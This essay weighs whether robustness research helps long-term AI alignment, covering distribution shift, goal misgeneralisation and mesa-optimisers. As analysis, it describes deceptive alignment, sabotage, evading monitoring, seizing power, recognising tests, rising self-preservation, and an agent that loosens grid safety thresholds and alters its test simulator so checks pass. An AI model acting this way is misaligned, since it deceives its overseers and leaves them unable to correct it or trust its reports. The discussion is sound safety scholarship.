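# Whether robustness and reliability research contributes to long-term AI alignment

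## What robustness research studies and why its link to alignment is disputed

Robustness and reliability research in machine learning studies whether systems keep working when conditions change, and whether people can tell when they have stopped working. Much of it concerns everyday products such as image classifiers, self-driving cars and chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether it also contributes to AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to try to do what their developers or users intend, and so helps protect against catastrophe from much more capable systems.

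A failure in medical imaging shows what robustness research studies. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The team scored each neural network by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

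The network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. The one trained on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on the NIH's. Neither did detectably worse on Indiana's images, but that set included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a modest drop could have gone undetected. A network trained on images from both hospitals had the highest score, 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but scored 0.815 on Indiana's.

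That 0.931 overstated how well the detector recognized pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two sets combined. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, helped by details such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the detector scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The researchers could not account for every difference between the hospitals'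 patients, but this experiment is strong evidence that reliance on hospital clues caused much of the drop in Indiana.

### The formal problem

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. Statisticians describe it with two probability distributions. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer in the data from which the system learns. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the probability of each combination in the setting where people use the system. Distribution shift occurs when P ≠ Q. An input or situation unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

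Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, set out the standard formulation. Let f be the system, x an input, y the correct answer, and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as f(x) gets further from y. The risk of f is its average loss:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

R(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Training searches for an f with low average loss on a finite sample from P, using that average to estimate R(f, P). But a patient in Indiana is affected by R(f, Q), which the training procedure does not include.

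Low risk under P does not by itself guarantee low risk under Q. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a small example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits these photographs is to identify the animal correctly. Another is to identify it correctly when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules are perfect on the training data, and a network can represent them about equally easily, but they disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the reason has to lie in which rules the learning method favours, since any number of photographs with red pixels would fit both.

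Some assumption must therefore connect P to Q. The survey *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) treats the field as a search for assumptions weak enough to hold in real problems and strong enough to be useful. A common one, covariate shift, is that some inputs become more or less frequent while the right answer for each input stays the same. Engineers can then weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs common in deployment count for more. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that the weights vary wildly unless P and Q are close, and that the assumption is untestable, so a system that relies on it can fail silently. The assumption probably fails in the X-ray case, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present wherever a radiologist raised it as a possibility. The other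 two sites used a stricter standard, so the same image could get different labels in different places.

Aaronson and colleagues propose another link. If the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of an input's n features, and all the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution under P and Q, then a learned rule that fits enough training examples will also be accurate under Q, however much everything else changes. For an error of at most ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where d measures how flexible the rules are. The guarantee doesn't cover the perverse rule for cats and dogs, because that rule uses the pixel, which changes. It doesn't cover a pneumonia detector that relies on a hospital's metal token, for the same reason.

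### Robustness, reliability and related terms

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing as intended under distribution shift or deliberate attack. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that a person or an optimiser chooses in order to cause failure. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut classes jailbreaks as a form of distribution shift.

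Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly, across repeated runs and under different conditions. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks, often with software tools) may complete a booking one day and fail at the identical booking the next. An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails at random from one that always fails on the same few tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness as one of four components of reliability, alongside consistency, safety and predictability, which is the system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same division and warns that a count of failures can mislead, because most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

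A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated detector gives X-rays a 70% chance of pneumonia, 70% of them show it. Distribution shift can harm calibration as well as accuracy, as Zech and colleagues found when they moved their networks between the NIH and Mount Sinai. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data so that the system or a person can respond.

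Modern chatbots are also trained using a reward model, a learned model that scores another model's outputs and so supplies its training signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and the chatbot is then trained to produce high-scoring responses. During this training, the chatbot begins to produce responses unlike the ones people compared, so the training itself creates a distribution shift for the reward model.

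### Trying and succeeding

Researchers use "alignment" in two ways. Critch, an AI researcher who in 2020 rated ten research areas by how much they help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction, distinguishes intent alignment, which means getting a system to *try* to do what people want, from impact alignment, which means getting it to *succeed*. Robustness work almost automatically counts as alignment work under the broader definition, impact alignment, because a system that breaks in a new setting does not succeed, so the dispute is about whether it also counts under the narrower definition, intent alignment.

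Amodei and colleagues illustrate their safety problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and two of its mishaps show the contrast. In one, the robot washes a pet with soap because it never encountered pets in training, though it may well be trying to do what its owner wants. In the other, the robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess with something it cannot see through. Here the robot is pursuing a goal its owner did not want, and more skill would make it better at hiding messes.

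The distinction is harder to apply to a real system because nobody can observe a goal directly. Plaut argues that a system's "true internal goal" may not be a coherent notion, and prefers to ask whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. Plaut still grants that a system that aims at safety and falls short differs in an important way from one that never aimed at it.

### How robustness came to count as AI safety

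Engineers and statisticians had already written extensively about changing conditions when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put the subject on a list of safety problems in 2016. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It set aside the superintelligence scenarios that had featured heavily in public discussion, on the ground that one could discuss accidents productively without them.

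Amodei and colleagues described five problems: side effects, reward hacking (a system gaming its score), overseeing a system whose work takes a lot of time or money to check, safe exploration, and distribution shift (facing situations unlike those in training). They sorted these by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. With distribution shift, the designers wrote down the right objective but the system still acts badly, for instance because its training data were too few or poorly chosen. Under shift, they wanted a system to perform well often, and to recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a person. They therefore treated unfamiliar situations separately from wrong objectives, a distinction that recurs in the later dispute.

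Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) regrouped the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which meant using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks. Robustness covered adversaries and rare, extreme events. One example was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The paper put OOD detection and calibration under monitoring because they help human operators know when to override a system. Alignment was the separate task of building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values.

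The 2021 paper mostly left the connection to extinction-level danger implicit. Hendrycks later explained in a co-written post that the paper was addressed to academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post revisited many of the same areas with that risk in view. Liu and colleagues complain that earlier writing linked distribution shift to AI safety by informal analogy. Their survey matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems by comparing formal definitions. The safety problems it covers are security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research, but it has no separate heading for alignment.

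### Relevance, transfer and added value

Whether robustness research helps with long-term alignment depends on three separate questions. The first is *relevance*, or whether the catastrophic risk is partly a failure under distribution shift. A dangerous system that behaved well in training and badly once its circumstances changed would be such a failure. Two other kinds of harm would not be: bad behaviour that was present in training but that developers missed or tolerated, and harm from interactions among many systems that are each safe alone.

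*Transfer* is the question of whether robustness methods work on goals as well as skills. Capability robustness is how far a system's skills carry over to new situations, and goal robustness is how far its intended goal carries over. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal nobody intended. Testing an image classifier's accuracy at a new hospital measures skill, and it is an open question what such a test indicates about an agent's goals.

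*Added value* depends on whether the work would be done anyway. A company whose cars or chatbots fail in unfamiliar conditions has a commercial reason to fix them. If that reason is strong enough, an extra researcher or grant changes little, even in a very important field.

Researchers hold three positions on these questions. Plaut argues that many safety failures, including some that people describe as rogue AI, are incorrect behaviour under distribution shift, so research on distribution shift is directly relevant to them. Others see the danger in a system's goals and argue that reliability makes a system better at pursuing those goals without changing them. Critch argues that technology companies will pay for robustness research themselves because they need robust systems to sell products. Critch's position is compatible with either of the others, since companies might fund the work whether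 or not it affects a system's goals.

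## The case that robustness work reduces long-term risk

### Failures that begin after release

Plaut makes the simplest argument for robustness work. Developers test AI systems and do not knowingly release one that behaves terribly. If a system behaves well enough in training to be released and then does harm in use, the cause is probably some difference between the two settings. In the notation of distribution shift, developers release a system f because its average loss on the training distribution P, written R(f, P), looks low. If its average loss on the deployment distribution Q, R(f, Q), turns out to be high, then either Q differs from P or the developers misjudged R(f, P).

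Plaut's examples range from ordinary accidents to rogue AI. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify people crossing outside a crosswalk. Face classifiers trained mostly on white faces did worse on other faces. The most extreme example is deceptive alignment, in which a system with unwanted goals pretends to share its developers' goals while they supervise it. Such a system would misbehave once supervision ended, and Plaut counts the end of supervision as a distribution shift. On this view, deceptive alignment, one of the most feared failures of advanced AI, has the same general form as a pneumonia detector failing at a new hospital.

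Plaut argues that better training would not remove the problem. A robot might learn to make coffee on worktops holding only mugs and ingredients, then find a vase in the way in a customer's kitchen. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. The developers could add vases to the training data, but they could not add everything a robot might meet, including things that do not exist yet. People are too few and too slow to watch every robot all the time, and an AI supervisor might also misjudge the vase. Plaut therefore wants systems that notice when they are in unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

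The shifts may also get larger as AI improves. If AI systems did most of the world's research, their inventions would keep moving the conditions they work in further from their training data. Mistakes would be harder to undo too. A company can usually withdraw a faulty system and retrain it, but that is much harder once a society depends on the system and anyone who switches it off loses ground to competitors.

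Plaut grants several exceptions. One is faults that exist in training but are too rare for tests to reveal. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of catching it, yet 100 million uses after release would produce about 100 dangerous acts, even if conditions stayed the same. Plaut also sets aside faults that developers knowingly accept, and harm from interactions between individually safe systems, even though adding more systems changes the conditions. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the danger can also arise before release, for instance if a training environment gives a system the chance to copy itself out of its developers' control.

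### How much the label explains

The argument's main weakness is that "distribution shift" is so broad. Something always differs between training and use, if only the date and the people involved, so anyone who looks for a shift after a failure will find one. Showing that the distributions differ does not establish what caused the failure or what would have prevented it. Zech and colleagues needed a separate experiment to trace much of their detector's drop in performance to its use of clues about which hospital an image came from.

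The remedies also differ. Training on images from more hospitals may well help a pneumonia detector, but it offers no obvious model for dealing with a deceptive system, which can already identify the behavior its developers want and would depart from it once they stopped monitoring it. Plaut reports that in one video game, where only the position of a small object changed, requesting help when sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors were triggered was no more useful than requesting it at random times. Plaut's group suspects that this shift was subtler than the ones such detectors usually face.

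Some researchers distinguish between kinds of distribution shift. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained on forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork falls between the training examples, and a six-tined fork falls outside them in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, differs in many respects at once. The post compares this last case to training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when running the world. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) instead separates new situations from new scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. Good behaviour may fail to carry over to either, and the paper treats the scaffold problem as more neglected.

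It is hard even to say what counts as unfamiliar to a language model. A commenter on the fork post had asked researchers about this for a couple of years without finding a good way to think about it, and the post's author replied that probably nobody has one. Plaut concedes part of the point. Language models learn first from an enormous body of text, most of which companies do not publish, and then from a smaller set of examples of desired behaviour, so a situation absent from the smaller set may be common in the larger one. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) gets around this by training its own safety monitors on a restricted dataset, so that the researchers know what the monitors were not trained on.

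A more demanding test is whether researchers can predict how a change in training will affect behaviour elsewhere. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three language models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. Their methods included instructions in the prompt and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Some results were unwelcome: averaged across the three models, fine-tuning for cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for rule-based ethics increased self-preservation.

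The team then compared ways of forecasting these side effects, measuring each by its rank correlation with what happened (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation). Running the same fine-tuning on other models predicted fine-tuning's side effects best, at 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model that saw descriptions of the experiment but no results, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once, and another AI model did the scoring, so individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. The side effects were regular enough to recur across models, which gives some support to Plaut's research programme. But the best forecasts came from repeating the experiment, and the researchers conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict". Plaut's argument is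 a good reason to study how behaviour changes between settings, but it gives much less reason to expect today's robustness methods to prevent the worst changes.

### Properties that people can test only in training

In a set of 2020 ratings, Critch judged that research on out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness taught people useful skills but contributed little directly to humanity's long-term fate. Part of its educational value, Critch wrote, was that it could help with questions such as how to know whether an operation that was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting will be safe a million times while the setting keeps changing.

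Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, replied that this is basically what OOD research is for. People can check during training whether a system has a property they want, such as honesty, but they need it to hold afterwards, in situations where they cannot check. Christiano saw two reasons to doubt that OOD research helps much. Checking for the property in the first place might be the harder problem, or each property might need such different treatment that general research achieves little. He countered the first by noting that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad had they seen it in training. Critch's reply was mostly about when companies release their systems, which affects whether extra research adds value but does not answer Christiano's point that the research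 is relevant.

Carlsmith also expects most of the risk of losing control to come from flagrant acts, such as hacking into data centres, sabotaging research or evading monitoring. These are easy to recognise as bad, but it is hard to make sure that a system will refuse to do them when it really could. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Researchers who find that a pneumonia detector fails in Indiana can retrain it. But to find out directly whether an AI system would seize power, they would have to give it a real opportunity, and if it succeeded they could not try again. Fewer tests are safe as systems improve, since a system that is very good at hacking, for example, may be dangerous to run on ordinary computer networks.

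Research on less dangerous shifts can still help. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that always has access to a button that would give it more computing power and make most tasks easier. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they have no fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, to test it with. They can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check whether the system still avoids pressing the button when it meets them. If it does, the developers have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. This test is ordinary OOD research applied to a property that matters for alignment.

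The inference works because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting Jets fans, but a first real chance to take power may not be much like anything developers can safely stage. The inference also assumes that the system is not deliberately misleading its developers. A system that wanted to press the button, and understood that its developers were watching, would leave it alone in every test. Carlsmith considers ruling out this kind of deception the hardest part of the whole problem. Commenters on *Broadening the training set for alignment* also worry that very unusual test scenarios look artificial, so a model may recognise them as tests. Studying generalisation on safe inputs therefore helps most once developers have dealt with deception by some other means.

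Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, go further and propose to "reduce alignment to generalization". They extend probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs in order to do well on new ones. Instead of one score that is supposed to capture everything people want, developers write many separate requirements. Each has its own loss ℓ, its own distribution of situations D and a threshold τ. A system h meets the requirement if its average loss is no higher than the threshold:

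E[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ τ, with x drawn from D

Developers train h on some of the requirements and hold out others. They aim to minimize the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole family, including the ones held out.

If developers score a self-driving car by how closely it imitates human drivers on average, a small improvement on wide, easy roads can outweigh worse handling of a rare hazard. With a separate threshold for handling hazards, better driving on easy roads cannot make up for collisions.

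Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing would show whether success on the training requirements extends to the family. They score each violation by the square of the amount by which a system's loss exceeds the threshold, so that the worst possible violation scores 1. To estimate the gap between the average score on the training requirements and on the whole family to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

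N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements and test each on 1/ε examples, alongside an equal number of tests on the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each.

This claim is much more definite than "the failure was a distribution shift". It doesn't depend on how the system works inside, but it does depend on drawing the new requirements independently from a family that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing such a family and understanding when learning will extend to unseen requirements are open problems. Carlsmith's difficulty also remains, because developers could not safely include a requirement about what the system does when it has a real chance to take over.

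### Lowering risk without changing goals

Robustness could also reduce the damage from a dangerous system without making the system any less dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from engineers who study industrial hazards:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

The owners of a chemical plant can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building the plant far from towns, and lower vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself.

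Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a company's AI agent will want to sabotage the company's work this year. If it does, it has a 50% chance of reaching a critical system before anyone notices, and then a 40% chance of getting past the safeguards there. The chance of successful sabotage is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%. Safeguards robust enough to fail only 10% of the time would cut this to 1%. Adding better monitoring that halved the agent's chance of reaching the system unnoticed would cut it to 0.5%. Neither measure would change the 20% chance that the agent wants to commit sabotage.

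Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only to indicate that the factors interact, and a change in one can affect another. If robustness research also made the agent more competent, the agent might reach the critical system every time instead of half the time. The risk would then remain at 4% even if the safeguards failed half as often.

In this scheme, wrong goals are an alignment problem, as are hazards such as power-seeking and dishonesty. Hendrycks makes the same distinction in a co-written post, which defines robustness as protection against hazards "from sources other than the model itself". The post lists several criticisms of OOD detection, including that catching an AI system in a deception would not make it want to be honest. So even these prominent advocates of robustness research do not claim that it corrects a system's goals directly. They do think it can influence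 those goals indirectly through training, since a reward model that is harder to fool should give a system less chance to learn to game its score.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that the remaining risk of extinction never becomes acceptable, as remaining risks do in most industries, because nobody can recover from extinction. They count reliability in "nines": a 90% chance of success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes the expected time until one about ten times longer, so further improvement stays valuable.

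Robustness work can improve only part of an AI system's overall reliability. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10%, half of it from wrong goals and half from failures that robustness could prevent. Perfect robustness would reduce the total to 5%, a gain of about a third of a nine of reliability. Any further gain would require work on goals, or safeguards that can contain a system with bad ones.

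Good goals are not enough on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that alignment matters little if hackers can make a system misaligned. A system that shares human values could still do serious harm if it behaves erratically when an important task depends on it. Models trained on much the same internet text may share weaknesses, so one attack could work on many of them. Failing to find a weakness does not prove that none exists, since people have found jailbreaks that automated searches missed.

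### Misalignment and misuse

Another argument compares robustness with other safety research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI might take control away from humanity if its goals differ from those its designers intended, but an operator could use it to dominate everyone else if it reliably does what its operators want. Many alignment techniques reduce the danger of an AI takeover by giving people finer control over an AI system's behaviour, which would also help a would-be dictator. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model provides feedback for training, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

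Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that robustness may largely escape this trade-off. Robustness research tries to make behaviour more stable without choosing what the behaviour should be, so they see no comparably direct path from it to catastrophic misuse. If it succeeded, it could stop people from using jailbreaks to make a well-behaved system cause harm. Some of this research also tries to keep a system's goals stable under distribution shift, which would reduce misalignment if the goals were good to begin with.

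The advantage of robustness is clearest against ordinary users, who can only send the system prompts. It is much less clear against the people who train the system, who could give it a harmful goal and then use the same research to make it pursue that goal dependably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise a related danger when designers choose a system's goals badly by mistake. Nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, so robustness might indirectly make misalignment worse. Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after training, but that also gives the wrong people a way to repurpose them. Designers need a system that accepts their corrections but resists attackers' attempts to change its goals, and making its behaviour more stable does not by itself achieve both.

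## The objection that reliability leaves a system's goals untouched

### Skills and goals can fail separately

Robustness research could succeed in making AI systems dependable and still leave them pursuing goals that nobody intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reasoning behind this objection with an agent learning to navigate mazes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in its training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. Its developers then put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to the blue door, as they intended, or it may steer skilfully to a red object every time. If it seeks red objects, improving its navigation would only help it reach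 them faster.

Training leaves the goal open because it selects systems by their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues consider learned systems that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective, which they call mesa-optimisers. They write the relationship as

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The base objective is the one developers train a network for, and the mesa-objective is the one the network has learned. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behaviour it produces, so if a network is trained on mazes, any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in those mazes does equally well. Once training ends, the base objective has no further influence, and the network uses its mesa-objective to decide what to do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative because nobody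 understood when training would produce networks with learned objectives of this kind.

Greater competence sometimes reveals that a system has the wrong goal. Another of their examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well and scores highly in training. If it later learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt, it stops cleaning. Most engineers would welcome a robot that understands the world better, but here the better understanding makes the robot useless as a cleaner.

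A short companion note, *2-D Robustness*, uses the argument to criticize how researchers measure robustness. They usually treat it as one quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations. The note proposes two, capability robustness and goal robustness (alignment). A system that loses its skills in a new situation breaks, but one that keeps its skills and not its goal could, if it were capable enough, hinder people's attempts to shut it down. So "more robustness is not always a good thing", and people might prefer some systems to become totally confused. The note acknowledges that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two quantities separately.

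*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training it shared its simulated world with an expert bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could see its reward falling. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by doing nothing or moving at random, so its skill at following the bot made its score worse.

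### A definition of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of failure a formal definition. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did and what happened. The definition compares two explanations of τ. On one, the agent was pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it was a "device", following a rule d that need not serve any goal. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

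p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

The weights η represent the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in a test environment unlike its training, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. That is, the agent does badly by the intended standard, but a goal explains its behaviour better than the lack of one. The same calculation indicates which goal it appears to be pursuing.

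Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. One policy kept walking to the goal's old location after they moved the goal, and they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. The probability was only 0.0674 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible. In their larger experiments, such as CoinRun, a video game in which an agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, they inferred the goal informally from the agent's behaviour.

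Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as able if it would do the task when given a different prompt, or after much less training than learning the task from scratch would take. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer recognise doors but could still walk to red objects might count as having the wrong goal.

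Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers reward exactly the right thing, whereas in goal misspecification the goal they set is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both as ways misalignment can arise. The objection to reliability research applies to both, because a system can pursue a badly chosen goal as competently as a badly learned one.

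### When better skills increase the expected harm

An example with assumed numbers shows when the objection has force. Let c be the chance that a system's skills carry over to a new situation, and g the chance that its goal does. Suppose that these are independent, that a confused system does 1 unit of harm, that a competent system with the wrong goal does 100, and that success does none. The expected loss is then

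(1 − c) + 100c(1 − g)

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.95 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| g = 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Making skills more robust raises the expected loss by about half when the goal carries over 95% of the time, but cuts it by about two thirds when the goal carries over 99.9% of the time. Better skills reduce the loss only if g, the share of new situations in which the goal carries over, is above 0.99. More generally, if pursuing the wrong goal causes K times as much loss as confusion, g must be above 1 − 1/K. For K = 5 that is 80%, which developers might well achieve, but for K = 1,000,000 the goal would have to fail less than once in a million new situations.

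Work on goals also becomes more valuable as skills improve. In the table, raising g from 0.95 to 0.999 saves 2.45 units when c is 0.5 and 4.41 when c is 0.9.

Much depends on K, and there are arguments for both large and small values. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only have accidents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An agent acting at random would probably never write a change that the operators accept. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, making a catastrophic blackout more likely.

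They also use a mathematical model to show that, under certain conditions, random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about the others, or only about others in the same known cluster. This is a strong assumption, because human preferences have more structure than that. Even in this model, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than no agent at all.

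The case for a small K is that a slightly wrong goal may do only slight harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. Let G_H(π) be how well a policy π does by human standards, and G_S(π) how well it does by the standard the system follows. If the two differ by at most ε for every available policy, then the policy with the highest G_S has a G_H at most 2ε below the maximum. In the worst case, G_S overrates that policy by ε and underrates the one that is best by human standards by ε. But the bound must hold for every available policy, including strange ones that nobody would think to test but a powerful optimiser might find, so finding only small errors on tested examples does not establish it.

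A wrong goal can do real but minor harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures harm against two reference points: how things would go if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly below the first. The further an outcome falls towards the second, the more catastrophic it is. In ordinary products, most mistaken goals probably lead to outcomes near the first point, whereas people who worry about AI takeover have in mind outcomes near the second.

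The example counts no benefit from success beyond avoiding harm. If each success were worth 10 units, then even with g at 0.95, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the expected net benefit from 1.75 to 3.95. The example also assumes that confusion does little harm, but a confused system in charge of a hospital or a power grid could do serious damage. If confusion caused a loss of 10 units instead of 1 (with no benefit from success), the same improvement in skills would lower the expected loss from 7.5 to 5.5. On the other hand, people usually notice a confused system and repair it, while a competent one may do harm for longer before anyone realises. Finally, the example holds g fixed while c changes. A training method that improved both could reduce the loss even where improving skills alone would raise it.

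The objection therefore shows that the value of more robust skills depends on how reliably the intended goal carries over and how bad the outcome would be if it didn't, not that reliability research is harmful in general. Better skills are almost certainly worth having in a chatbot that helps with tax forms. But if a system could take control of major infrastructure, being only 95% confident that it had the intended goal would be alarming, and greater competence could well make matters worse.

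### Training data that fit several goals

Greater skill does not necessarily correct a system's goal, though one might expect a very capable system to work out what its developers meant. In Plaut's example, a coffee robot's training left open whether breaking a vase was good or bad. Better eyesight and a steadier arm would help the robot avoid the vase or smash it more precisely, but would not help it learn which its owner would prefer.

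Capability helps a system know what people want. For example, a robot that had learned a lot about people could guess that owners dislike broken vases. But Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that models its developers' objective and one that has adopted that objective as its own. A system that only models the objective could predict perfectly that its owner would be upset and still break the vase.

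Richer training data may not settle the matter either. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Developers reward an agent when the lamp lights. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it is given for the light, but training that selects agents by their behaviour does not favour the agent that wants light.

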